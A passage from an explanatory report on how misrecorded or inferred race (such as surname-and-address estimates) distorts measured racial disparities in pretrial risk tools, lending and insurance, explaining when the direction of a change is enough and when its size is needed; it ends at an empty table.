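# Measuring racial disparities in high-stakes decisions: when the direction of change is enough and when the size is needed

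## Disparity figures, records of race, and two kinds of claim

A racial disparity is a difference between racial groups in how often their members experience a particular decision or mistake. Courts, police forces, lenders, employers and technology companies measure these differences to learn whether officials or algorithms treat groups unequally. To do so, they need to know each person's outcome and race, but records of race are often wrong or missing. In the United States, an officer may have judged a person's race by eye, a statistical model may have estimated it from a surname and an address, or nobody may have recorded it. These records don't have to be as good to show that a disparity has fallen as they do to show how large it is.

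A hypothetical county court uses a pretrial risk assessment tool, a formula that scores arrested people on the chance that they will miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. The court is thinking of replacing tool A with tool B and has run both on past defendants. Its files list each defendant's race, copied from the police report. The judges may ask which tool has the smaller gap between Black and white defendants, or how large the gap is.

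*CA SB36*, a 2019 California statute, requires agencies to validate their pretrial risk assessment tools at least every three years, including for any disparate effect or bias by race or ethnicity. Some counties have switched tools, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release*. The Judicial Council's *SB 36* (2024) tabulates results by race for several tools, using records from sheriffs, probation departments, courts and the state justice department, whose systems do not fully match.

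### Measuring the gap

Suppose the court's files cover 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants, all released before trial, and that, for now, every race entry is correct. These invented counts show how tool A performed.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested, flagged as high risk | 260 | 165 |
| Rearrested, not flagged | 140 | 135 |
| Not rearrested, flagged as high risk | 180 | 105 |
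| Not rearrested, not flagged | 420 | 595 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The decision rate is the share of a whole group that the tool flags. It is 440 of 1,000 (44%) for Black defendants and 270 of 1,000 (27%) for white defendants, a difference of 17 percentage points and a ratio of 1.63. The false positive rate is the share of people not rearrested whom the tool flagged. It is 180 of 600 (30%) for Black defendants and 105 of 700 (15%) for white defendants, a difference of 15 points and a ratio of 2. The false negative rate is the share of rearrested people whom the tool did not flag. It is 140 of 400 (35%) for Black defendants and 135 of 300 (45%) for white defendants, a difference of minus 10 points and a ratio of 0.78. Some researchers report the true positive rate instead, as *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) does.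 That gives the same difference with the sign reversed.

The choice among these measures can decide an argument. The best-known dispute of this kind was over the COMPAS risk score in Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool disproportionately labelled Black defendants as high risk when they did not go on to face a new charge. According to the Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019), the company behind COMPAS replied that the tool's overall predictive accuracy was similar across racial groups, which can be true even if ProPublica's finding is also true.

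The difference and the ratio can also move in opposite directions. Suppose tool B wrongly flags 72 of the 600 Black defendants who were not rearrested (12%) and 35 of the 700 white ones (5%). The difference has fallen from 15 points to 7, while the ratio has risen from 2 to 2.4. A ratio also depends on which outcome is counted. Tool A's ratio of 1.63 for being flagged becomes 0.77 (56% over 73%) for not being flagged, although the difference is 17 points either way. Auditors compare the second form with the "four-fifths" threshold of 0.80 from US employment law. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) puts the race ratio for a standard classifier on the COMPAS data at 0.645. "Group disparity" without further description means the difference in percentage points.

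### From "a gap exists" to "the gap is this large"

The weakest claim a disparity figure can support is that a gap exists. In roughly increasing order of strength, the other claims are that a particular group is worse off, that the gap has shrunk over time or in the move from one tool to another, that it exceeds some threshold, and that it has a specific size (a point estimate). The order is only rough because proof that a gap exceeds 5 points does not show whether it is shrinking. But anyone who knows the size at both dates can derive all the other claims, whereas the size cannot be derived from them.

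*Have Racial Disparities in Law Enforcement Stops Narrowed?* (Lofstrom, Martin and colleagues, 2026), from the Public Policy Institute of California, found that the Black-white gap in stop rates by the state's large police departments fell by 57% between 2019 and 2023. It adds that agencies may not have reported every stop, at least for a time. If reporting was complete in 2019 and departments later left out the same share of stops for each group, they would have had to omit 57% of all stops in 2023 for the true gap to have stayed level. A much smaller omission would make the 57% figure wrong, so the direction of change is more certain than its size. The direction also depends on the measure. In a briefing on the same study, Lofstrom, Martin and Susanto (2026) put the Black-white gap in police search rates among people already stopped at 8.5 percentage points in 2023, and that gap had widened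 somewhat.

Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, distinguish a gap that an auditor can detect from one that is too large to accept. The auditor sets a tolerance in advance and computes a lower confidence bound, the smallest disparity that is plausible given the data. If the bound is above the tolerance, the auditor declares a violation. If it is between zero and the tolerance, there is evidence of a gap but not that the gap is unacceptable. If it is zero, the audit has not established a gap in that direction, though one may still exist. For tool A's 15-point gap in false positives, an ordinary 95% lower bound is about 11 points, so the court could declare a violation at a tolerance of 10 points but not at 12. The method treats each person's group as known, so errors in recorded race carry over into the bound.

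That bound reflects imprecision, the spread that comes from having a limited number of cases. The usual 95% interval for tool A's gap runs from about 10.5 to 19.5 points, and with a tenth as many defendants it would run from about 1 to 29. Auditors who split their data by race, sex and age together soon reach groups too small for any realistic gap to be detected. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls this region the "no-power zone".

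Statistical bias is different from imprecision. NAPSA, the US association of pretrial services agencies, defines it as the difference between an estimate's expected value and the quantity it estimates, so a biased figure is wrong on average. Adding records makes an estimate more precise but doesn't reduce its bias. Misrecorded race mainly causes bias, so a database of a million cases can yield a very narrow interval that excludes the true value.

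About 6% of LinkedIn's US members had stated their race in a voluntary survey, and those who answered were not typical of the rest. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company tried to correct for this self-selection statistically. The corrected estimates had the right direction, but the team could not get the size right. They abandoned the method partly for that reason, calling the size "pivotal" for any later effort to reduce the gap.

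### Self-reported, recorded and inferred race

Self-reported race is the race or ethnicity that a person or their family gives. It is the preferred measure under US federal guidelines, but some people describe themselves differently at different times of life or in different settings.

Recorded race is what an official enters in an agency's file, often from appearance. Finlay, Luh and Mueller-Smith (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity (Mis)measurement in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, studied how this entry passes between agencies by interviewing seven people familiar with agency record-keeping and reading five sets of official procedures. The arresting officer's entry in the police incident report goes on to jails, prosecutors and courts. Court staff have little reason to check it, because using race in a proceeding could be illegal, and correcting it requires formal paperwork. Prosecutors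 may also hesitate to contradict the original report, since the defence could use the change to suggest that police had the wrong person. Prisons take more care, because they consider race when trying to keep rival gangs apart. Finlay and colleagues found that the agency's entry disagreed with a second measure of race, mostly reported by the person or their family, for 17% of defendants and 10% of prison inmates.

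Inferred race is a probability, or a guess, that an analyst computes from other data. The standard US method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It starts from census figures on the racial make-up of people with a given surname, then adjusts them by where the person lives:

Pr(race | surname, area) = Pr(race | surname) × Pr(area | race) ÷ (the sum of that product over all races)

Suppose 60% of people with some surname are white and 40% are Black, and a neighbourhood holds 1 in 10,000 of the country's white residents and 4 in 10,000 of its Black residents. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures for each group gives a white-to-Black ratio of 0.6 to 1.6, so a resident with that surname has a 73% probability of being Black. The area can outweigh the name, as it also does in a table of mock cases in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement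 in the U.S* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024), where a person named Johnson in ZIP code 00603, in Puerto Rico, has an 89% probability of being Hispanic.

The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated within a racial group. Badrinarayanan and colleagues concede that this is probably not strictly true; Asian Americans named Kim, for instance, may be more common in Los Angeles's Koreatown than elsewhere. Analysts still use BISG because they often have nothing better. *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026) relies on it in a study of Los Angeles because most states do not ask for race when people register to vote. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) points out that good guesses about race do not guarantee a good estimate of a disparity, because the remaining errors may be related to the outcome.

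The right measure of race depends on the question, so self-report is not always the standard for judging the other two. California requires police to record the race they perceive in each person they stop. The Racial and Identity Profiling Advisory Board's *2026 Report* (2026) explains that profiling depends in part on the officer's perception, which self-identification would not capture. The California Department of Justice (2026) notes in a draft on stop data that state rules forbid officers to ask people their race. San Francisco Digital Services' *State of California*, a guide to the city's data standards, cautions that these rules apply only to police stops and that standards built on self-identification usually lead to different categories.

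An officer's record of a person's race may be the best evidence for studying discrimination by that officer, provided the officer wrote down what he or she saw. Self-report is better for measuring the rate at which people who call themselves Native American go to prison. Some studies need both kinds of record. Lofstrom and colleagues divide the number of stops, grouped by the race officers perceived, by census and state population counts, in which people mostly report their own race. A man whom officers see as Black but who reports two races to the census can be counted in one group in the stops and in another in the population.

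The county court's tools have no access to the defendant's face. If the judges want to know how false alarms are distributed across self-identified racial groups, self-report is the standard and the police entry is an error-prone substitute. "True race" means race under whichever definition the question calls for, and an entry is misrecorded only if it differs from race under that definition.

### Errors that follow the outcome

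Errors in recorded race are outcome-independent when, among people of the same true race, they are unrelated to the decision or outcome under study. For example, a clerk might mistype one entry in twenty regardless of what happened in the case. Such errors mix the two groups together, which pulls the measured gap toward zero unless the errors are bad enough to swap the groups.

Misrecording of race is outcome-dependent when, among people of the same true race, errors are more common for some outcomes than for others. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) give an invented example from lending in *Fairness Under Unawareness*. A rich neighbourhood holds 70 people of race *a* and 30 of race *b*, and a poor one holds 30 of *a* and 70 of *b*. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for *a* and 30% for *b*, a gap of 40 points.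 An analyst who infers race from neighbourhood counts all the rich residents as *a* and all the poor residents as *b*, and finds a gap of 100 points. The members of *b* whom the analyst misclassifies are exactly those who got loans. With other patterns of error, the measured gap can be too small or even in the wrong direction.

A court could create this problem while trying to improve its data. If staff replaced police entries with the more accurate prison entries for defendants who had gone to prison, the remaining errors would be concentrated among those who had not. That would distort any comparison of imprisonment rates.

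### Two directional claims

A directional claim states whether a disparity has risen or fallen, or which group is worse off, without giving a size. Two such claims sound alike but need different evidence.

A gap measured with recorded race can fall even when the true gap has not. Suppose the true gap between two groups of equal size is 15 points. If clerks mislabel a tenth of each group at random, the recorded gap is 12 points. If their work gets worse and they mislabel a fifth, it falls to 9, though the true gap is still 15. A comparison across years therefore needs some assurance that the records stayed equally accurate. The court's comparison of tools A and B is safer because it uses the same defendants and the same race entries for both. Errors unrelated to either tool's flags shrink both gaps in false positive rates by the same proportion, so the tool with the smaller recorded gap also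 has the smaller true one, sampling error aside. This may not hold if the errors are related to one tool's flags, as they might be if tool B scored people partly by address and the court had also inferred race from address.

The other claim is that an intervention designed with recorded race reduces the true gap. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, proved a result of this kind for a standard repair. The repair changes some of a classifier's yes-or-no predictions at random, with probabilities that differ by group, until both groups have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, a condition called equalized odds. They proved that even when the designer computes those probabilities from data with faulty group labels, the repair cannot widen the true gap in either rate if two conditions hold. First,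 among people of the same true group and the same actual outcome, the labelling errors must be unrelated to the classifier's original prediction. Second, for people with each actual outcome, the shares mislabelled in the two groups must add up to no more than one, with neither group wholly mislabelled. If the shares add up to less than one, any existing gap shrinks. The proof also assumes that the repaired classifier receives each person's true group when it is in use, which a court that has only police entries could not supply.

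Neither claim implies the other. Suppose a repair cuts the true gap from 15 points to 13. Meanwhile, the court improves its records, so that clerks who used to mislabel a fifth of each group now mislabel a twentieth. The recorded gap rises from 9 points to nearly 12, and a court that trusted the recorded trend would abandon the repair even though it reduced the true gap.

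## Which decisions need the direction and which need the size

A lender that wants a new credit model can usually build several that predict default about equally well. If it has decided in advance how much accuracy it is willing to lose, it can drop the models that lose more than that and pick the one with the smallest racial gap in approval rates. It needs to know which gap is smallest, but not how large the gaps are.

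Suppose a lender's current model approves 60% of white applicants and 51% of Black applicants, while an equally accurate alternative approves 60% and 54%. The lender has no record of applicants' race, so it has to infer it. The two groups are the same size, and the inference assigns a random fifth of each to the other. The lender then measures gaps of 5.4 and 3.6 percentage points, where the true gaps are 9 and 6. Both measurements are much too low, but the lender can still correctly identify the alternative as the model with the smaller gap.

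The lender could also wrongly conclude from the same data that it had no problem to fix. Lenders often divide one group's approval rate by the other's and call the result the adverse impact ratio. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) reports a suggestion that a ratio below 0.90 is large enough to matter in practice. The current model's true ratio is 0.85, but the lender would measure 0.91 and might never look for an alternative.

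### The less discriminatory alternative

A policy has a disparate impact when it applies the same rules to everyone but harms one group more than another. US law restricts such policies in employment, housing and credit, even when the harm is unintended. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) describes how a case proceeds. The plaintiff shows that a practice has a disparate impact, and the defendant responds that it meets a legitimate business need. Even if the court agrees with the defendant, the plaintiff can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, a different practice that would meet the same need with less disparity.

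*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) gives the example of a rejected applicant who produces a credit model that is equally accurate but has a smaller gap in selection rates. That claim needs only the direction of the difference. The plaintiff's opening claim may also need the size. Gillis and colleagues note that courts disagree on whether the initial disparity must be large enough to matter in practice as well as statistically significant. Gillis and colleagues treat whether a model's gap is big enough to trigger scrutiny separately from which alternatives the law would then accept. In their simulation on a set of German credit records, a model with a gap between men and women of more than 10 but less than 15 points triggers scrutiny at the lower threshold but not at the higher one. A measurement error of a few points could change whether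 a model triggers scrutiny without changing which candidate model has the smaller gap.

Less discriminatory alternatives are common because two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. The lender Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor look for them. According to a 2024 paper by Black and colleagues, the monitor found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white ones. It then searched for alternatives by trying every subset of the model's input variables and adjusting the training settings. It counted a model as equally good if its performance fell within the margin of uncertainty of Upstart's performance measure, and it found several such models with less disparity. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it would reduce accuracy too much. They disagreed about how to compare the models' performance, and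 a more exact figure for the racial gap would not have settled that.

A ranking can still fail to hold for new applicants. Laufer and colleagues construct a rule that approves exactly the people who repaid in one dataset and everyone in a second. It has perfect accuracy on the first dataset and no disparity on the second, but it is useless for lending. Developers usually guard against this by testing a model on records they didn't use to build it. A court judging a plaintiff's proposed alternative may have no such records, so Laufer and colleagues want the court to consider whether the model could reasonably be expected to perform as well on future applicants, based partly on how complicated the model is.

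### What lenders do

Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators about testing at US lenders. Every interviewee at a firm subject to fair lending law described a compliance unit. Firms generally sort their models by risk and examine most closely those that approve or price loans. Practice otherwise varied widely, partly because regulators had never said which measure of disparity to use or how large a gap was too large. One institution compared each group's predicted default rate with that group's historical rate, and considered the model low risk if it did not worsen the existing disparity.

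The search for alternatives was often crude. Most interviewees described removing one input variable at a time and retraining the model. A few firms built thousands of candidate models, kept those that performed within 1% to 2% of the original, and chose the one with the least disparity. Others would accept no loss of performance. One vendor asked why a firm that let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it could not accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity.

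Many lenders also keep race data away from the people who build their models. An engineer said that model builders might learn only that they had to change a model, without seeing the disparity analysis that would show them how. Another firm gave its builders an automatic bias estimator but limited the number of runs, because repeated queries might let them use race indirectly.

Outside mortgage lending, firms generally have no data on self-reported race and rely on BISG, which infers race from surname and address. The hypothetical lender at the start of this section could trust its ranking because its errors were random, but BISG's errors may not be. If a lender tests removing a variable based on ZIP code, it changes how the model uses location while also using location to infer race. The measured gap could then fall by more than the true gap, or fall when the true gap did not. The same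 problem arises whenever a lender removes variables one at a time and one of them is correlated with neighbourhood.

Size also matters when a lender has not decided in advance how much accuracy it would give up to reduce a disparity. An executive deciding whether to give up 1% of accuracy may want to know how many more Black applicants would get loans. Black and colleagues (2024) argue that firms should bear higher search costs when the disparity is more severe, so a lender that underestimates its gap may stop searching too soon.

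### Disparate-impact law in late 2026

Federal agencies have withdrawn much of the enforcement behind these practices. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates lenders under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, finalised a rule that ends its use of disparate impact in enforcing that law, with an effective date of July 21 (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*, 2026). One lawsuit to overturn the rule is pending in the District of Columbia, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed another on October 29 (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

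The rule does not settle what the Act itself prohibits. In a note to their interview study, Black and colleagues point out that courts have consistently read the Act as covering disparate impact. Disparate-impact claims are more secure under the Fair Housing Act, which applies to mortgages, because the Supreme Court upheld them in 2015. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to rescind its own disparate-impact regulation. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* concludes that this would leave the Fair Housing Act's protections in place but make them harder to enforce. In employment, Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991.

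Other agencies have also cut back their disparate-impact rules or enforcement. The Justice Department rescinded disparate-impact provisions in its regulations in December 2025 (National Apartment Association, *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*). The Education Department rescinded its rule in July 2026 (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026), and the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026). Some states still have strict rules, including California, Massachusetts and New Jersey (American Banker, *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*). In September, fourteen state attorneys general said they would continue to enforce civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys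 General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, 2026).

Lenders can therefore still face claims from borrowers and states. But the people Black and colleagues interviewed said that federal examinations led their firms to test models and look for alternatives much more than private lawsuits did. Fewer lenders may now test their models and look for alternatives.

### Damages and thresholds

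In December 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department settled a case against the auto lender Ally for $80 million in damages and $18 million in penalties. Ally bought loans from car dealers and let the dealers add a markup to the interest rate. The agencies alleged that, compared with white borrowers, Black borrowers paid about 0.29 percentage points more in markup, Hispanic borrowers 0.20 more, and Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers 0.22 more. They estimated that more than 235,000 borrowers were harmed. Ally had no record of its borrowers' race, so the agencies used BISG to estimate it.

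The damages come to about $340 per borrower. An error in the markup gap would change how much each borrower was owed. If the true gap for Black borrowers had been 0.22 points, the 0.29 figure would have overstated their loss by about a third. An error in the number of minority borrowers would change how many people were owed money, and errors about individual borrowers' race would send some cheques to the wrong people. BISG-based estimates of a disparity can be too high or too low.

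Stopping the practice required less information. In later cases against the finance arms of Honda and Toyota, which also concerned dealer markups, the CFPB listed three alternative policies that each lender could adopt. Evidence that an alternative would reduce the disparity was enough to prefer it in that respect, but not enough to calculate compensation for past borrowers.

Insurance regulators have considered thresholds for the size of a disparity. A 2021 Colorado law prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race. In September 2023, the state's Division of Insurance published a draft test that would have required life insurers to infer applicants' race from their names and addresses and compare approval rates. If a group's rate differed from that of white applicants by at least five percentage points, and the difference was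 statistically significant, the insurer would have had to investigate which variables were responsible.

A true gap of 6 points would trigger that investigation if it were measured accurately. If random errors in inferred race shrank the measured gap by a fifth, to 4.8 points, the insurer would do nothing more. The Division has adopted a separate regulation on how insurers must oversee their data and models, and extended it to car and health insurers in October 2025. It had not adopted the five-point test by then.

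### Criminal justice

The hypothetical county court can rank its two risk tools without knowing the size of either gap, but it may need the size to decide whether to use a tool at all. Suppose the judges refuse to use any tool whose gap in false positive rates is more than 5 points. Tool B's true gap is 7 points, so they should reject it. But if the police mislabel a fifth of each group at random in their entries, the recorded gap is about 4.2 points, and the judges will adopt the tool. Tool A's recorded gap would still be larger, at about 9 points.

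People use published incarceration rates in many ways, often without knowing how statisticians produced them. The Bureau of Justice Statistics put the 2022 imprisonment rate at 1,196 per 100,000 Black adults and 229 per 100,000 white adults, a ratio of 5.2. If the published Black rate were 10% below its true value and the white rate were correct, the true ratio would be 5.8. Either ratio shows a very large disparity, but the difference matters more to someone comparing states, setting a target for reducing the ratio, or estimating how many people a sentencing change would affect.

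The federal prison system uses a tool called PATTERN to sort prisoners into four risk classes. People in the minimum and low classes can generally use credits earned in prison programmes to leave prison earlier. In a January 2022 NPR report, Aamra Ahmad of the American Civil Liberties Union cited a Justice Department finding that 7% of Black people in its sample were in the minimum class, against 21% of white people. If random errors in recorded race had shrunk that 14-point gap by a fifth, the true gap would be 17.5 points. The National Institute of Justice, which reviews the tool, also compares predicted and actual reoffending in each racial group. In its 2021 review, it reported that PATTERN overpredicted general reoffending for Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people. Officials who wanted to correct this would need to know the size of the error, because correcting too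 little would leave some people in too high a risk class and correcting too much would move some into too low a class.

Courts have sometimes accepted a disparity figure because the gap was so large. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the Supreme Court considered grand jury selection in a Texas county where 79% of the population was Mexican American. Over 11 years the county had summoned 870 people, of whom 339, or 39%, had Spanish surnames. That was 349 fewer than the county's population would predict. Surnames are an imperfect guide to ethnicity, but surname errors could account for the whole gap only if about two-thirds of the people without Spanish surnames were Mexican American. The Court found that the figures supported an inference of discrimination, and that the state had not rebutted it.

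In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), Warren McCleskey, a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer, relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases by David Baldus and colleagues. Defendants charged with killing white people received death sentences in 11% of cases, compared with 1% for those charged with killing Black people. After adjusting for 39 other factors, the study estimated that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white. The Court assumed that the study was statistically valid but ruled against McCleskey by five votes to four because he had not proved that anyone in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose, which a more accurate figure would not have proved either.

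California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 responded to that decision. Defendants can challenge a charge, conviction or sentence by showing, among other things, that prosecutors or courts have treated people of their race more harshly than similar defendants of other races. The difference must be "significant", but the Act sets no minimum size, and courts may consider statistical significance but the Act does not require it. A defendant could still lose if errors shrink the recorded gap and make a substantial difference look minor. If the defendant wins, the remedy may be a reduced charge or a new sentence, neither of which depends on the exact size of the gap across the county.

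Other remedies require knowing the size of the gap. If the county court cut the false positive rate among Black defendants by the recorded 9 points to close tool A's gap, 6 of the true 15 points would remain. If errors in the race data had instead made the recorded gap too large, the same approach would leave white defendants with the higher false positive rate. Even with an accurate measurement, a remedy that treats individuals differently by race would face constitutional objections.

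### Where the contrast is less clear

Lending and criminal justice both include some decisions that need a size and others that don't. Lenders need a size when they apply a threshold or pay damages, but a ranking is enough for some of their other decisions. Many evaluations of justice reforms need only a direction. Kentucky, for example, required judges to consider a risk score before deciding on pretrial release. Megan Stevenson's 2018 study found that this had no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for regional trends. A legislator who wanted to know whether the reform had narrowed the gap could use that finding without knowing how large the gap was. Random errors in the race entries would only make a real change look smaller and harder to detect, as long as the entries were equally accurate before and after the reform.

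The legislator might still need to know the size of any change in the racial gap to weigh it against the reform's other effects. Stevenson also found that missed court dates and crime by people awaiting trial rose. If the reform had narrowed the gap, a 10-point reduction would have counted for much more against these increases than a half-point one.

A real improvement may also not be enough. Tool B's gap is less than half of tool A's but still more than the 5 points the judges were willing to accept. Proof that a new tool is better than the old one does not show that its gap is within the tolerance Tang and colleagues would have an auditor set.

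### Screening and certification

An auditor who has a tolerance can wrongly conclude that a disparity exceeds it, or miss one that does. Tang and colleagues design different tests depending on which mistake is worse. Certification is a formal finding that a disparity exceeds the tolerance. A false finding could lead to penalties or force an agency to abandon an acceptable tool, so the certification test limits the chance of one to a chosen level, such as 5%, even when the true disparity is exactly at the tolerance. Screening is an early warning that prompts a closer look. Missing a problem may do more harm than a false alarm at this stage, so the screening test gives extra weight to signs that the disparity is above the tolerance.

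Tang and colleagues simulated audits of 26 groups at once. When every group was exactly at the tolerance, the certification test wrongly flagged at least one group in 5% of audits, and the most sensitive screening test did so in 90%. When every group was modestly over the tolerance, the certification test flagged 12% of the groups and the screening test flagged 46%. A court could reasonably use the screening test to decide which tools to investigate, but it should not treat a flag as proof of a violation.

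They also applied the tests to 2,174 Black and white defendants whom COMPAS had rated 5 or higher on its ten-point scale. The Black defendants in this group were more likely to reoffend, which supports the narrow claim by the tool's makers that a high score was no less accurate for Black defendants than for white ones. The 90% lower bound on the difference was 2.5 percentage points, so an auditor could certify that the difference exceeded a tolerance of 1 point but not one of 3.

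If errors in recorded race were unrelated to reoffending among these defendants, they would generally have made the measured gap smaller than the true one. The finding that the gap exceeded 1 point would then stand, but the failure to certify at 3 points would be inconclusive, because the gap might have passed that threshold with correct records. If the errors were related to reoffending, even the finding at 1 point could be wrong.

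## How misrecorded race changes a measured disparity

When errors in recorded race are unrelated to the outcome, they shrink the measured gap between two groups by an exact proportion. That proportion depends on each recorded group's purity, the share of people recorded in the group who actually belong to it.

### Two groups

Suppose a court's file sorts defendants into groups a and b, and a risk tool flags some of them. A share p of the people recorded in a truly belong to a, and the rest belong to b. A share q of the people recorded in b truly belong to b, and the rest belong to a. The tool's true flag rates are x for group a and y for group b. If the errors are outcome-independent, members of a have the same flag rate, x, wherever the file puts them, and members of b likewise have the rate y. Each recorded rate is then a weighted average of the two true rates:

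recorded rate for a = p × x + (1 − p) × y

recorded rate for b = q × y + (1 − q) × x

Subtracting the second from the first gives:

measured gap = (p + q − 1) × (x − y)

The attenuation factor is p + q − 1. With purities p = 0.9 and q = 0.7, it is 0.6. If the tool truly flags 40% of group a and 20% of group b, the recorded rates are 38% and 26%, so the measured gap is 12 points instead of 20. The rate for b is further off because a larger share of the people recorded in b are misrecorded.

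*Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) proved this result for gaps in both decision rates and error rates. *lBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) derived it for analysts who use BISG to assign each person to the most likely race. Even if every BISG probability is correct, the assigned labels shrink the measured gap within each area, as long as surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in that area.

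The factor is positive when p and q add up to more than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, the two recorded groups have the same racial mix, so the measured gap is zero whatever the true gap is. If they add up to less than 1, the labels are closer to swapped than to correct, and the measured gap has the wrong sign. One purity can be below one half without reversing the sign, as long as the two still add up to more than 1.

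Purity depends on the sizes of the groups as well as on how often clerks mislabel people. Suppose clerks mislabel a tenth of each group. With 500 Black and 500 white defendants, both purities are 0.9 and the factor is 0.8. With 100 Black and 900 white defendants, the clerks record 90 Black people as Black but also record 90 white people as Black, so the recorded Black group's purity is only 0.5. The recorded white group is almost 99% pure, and the factor is 0.49. A true gap of 20 points would look like 16 points in the first case and about 10 in the second.

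The formula describes the average result, or the result in a very large file. *Information bias*, a guide to errors in cancer studies from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), notes that chance can still push a single study's estimate away from zero. More records make such a chance error less likely but don't remove the bias. With 1,000 people in each recorded group, the usual 95% interval around the measured 12 points runs from about 8 to 16, which excludes the true 20. In a simulation in Kurbucz (2026), *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities*, intervals based on each person's most likely group were 39% narrower than the correct ones and contained the true value only 1% of the time.

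### Why a percentage reduction can be right when the levels are wrong

Suppose the court tries a new tool that flags 30% of group a and still flags 20% of group b. The purities are still 0.9 and 0.7.

| | Group a | Group b | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tool, true race | 40% | 20% | 20 points | 2.00 |
| Old tool, recorded race | 38% | 26% | 12 points | 1.46 |
| New tool, true race | 30% | 20% | 10 points | 1.50 |
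| New tool, recorded race | 29% | 23% | 6 points | 1.26 |

The true gap falls from 20 points to 10, and the measured gap falls from 12 to 6. The court would correctly conclude that the new tool halves the gap, but it would understate the size of the gap both times. Misrecorded race multiplies both true gaps by 0.6, so that factor cancels when the court divides one measured gap by the other.

Misrecording does distort the changes in the separate group rates and the ratio. In the file, group b's rate falls from 26% to 23%, although the new tool treats group b exactly as the old one did. The ratio's true excess over 1 falls by half, from 1.00 to 0.50, but in the file it falls by 43%, from 0.46 to 0.26. A court that wants a percentage reduction from imperfect records should therefore calculate it from the difference in rates.

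Like the earlier comparison of tools A and B, the cancellation requires that both tools be assessed on the same records, with race entered by the same process, and that errors in recorded race be unrelated to either tool's decisions among people of the same true race.

Comparisons between years often fail the first requirement, even if the clerks are as careful as before. Suppose clerks mislabel a tenth of each group in both years, and the true gap stays at 20 points. If the court's caseload changed from 500 Black and 500 white defendants to 100 Black and 900 white, the measured gap would fall from 16 points to about 10. An analyst could report a reduction of nearly 40% that came entirely from the change in caseload.

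The cancellation also doesn't help a court that has set a limit on the gap. Lamy and colleagues show that the limit has to shrink by the same factor as the gap. With purities of 0.9 and 0.7, a court that will accept a true gap of at most 5 points should reject any tool whose recorded gap exceeds 3. The court needs to know the purities to adjust the limit, and it could estimate them from a validation sample.

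An agency knows the error rate in advance if it adds the errors itself. Lamy and colleagues suggest randomly changing some race entries before releasing data, to protect people's privacy, and publishing the rate of changes with the file. If the original entries were correct, the two groups were equal in size and the agency switched a fifth of each, researchers could divide the measured gap by 0.6 to estimate the original gap. They would need more records to get the same precision as with the original data, because dividing by 0.6 also enlarges the chance variation.

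### Gaps in error rates

The false positive rate covers only people who were not rearrested, and the false negative rate covers only people who were. A gap in either rate therefore has its own attenuation factor, based on the purities among the people that rate covers. The conditions must also hold within each outcome. For example, among people of the same true race who were not rearrested, errors in recorded race must be unrelated to whether the tool flagged them.

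The two factors can differ a great deal. In the county court's original figures for tool A, the false positive rate was 15 points higher for Black defendants and the false negative rate was 10 points lower. Suppose clerks mislabel a fifth of the defendants of each race who were not rearrested, but only a twentieth of those who were, because a new arrest gives someone a reason to check the file. The factor is 0.60 among the 600 Black and 700 white defendants who were not rearrested, and 0.90 among the 400 Black and 300 white defendants who were. The court would measure a false positive gap of 9 points and a false negative gap of minus 9. It might conclude that the two gaps were the same size, when the true false positive gap is 1.5 times as large as the true false negative gap.

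Even if clerks were equally careful with everyone, the factors would usually differ slightly because purity depends on the racial mix. In this example, Black defendants make up 57% of the people who were rearrested and 46% of those who were not.

### Three or more groups

With three groups, the measured gap between two of them also depends on the third. Suppose a court detains 20% of 500 white defendants, 35% of 300 Black defendants and 30% of 200 Hispanic defendants. Its clerks record 85% of the Hispanic defendants as white, whether or not the court detained them, and make no other mistakes.

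| | Defendants | Detained | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
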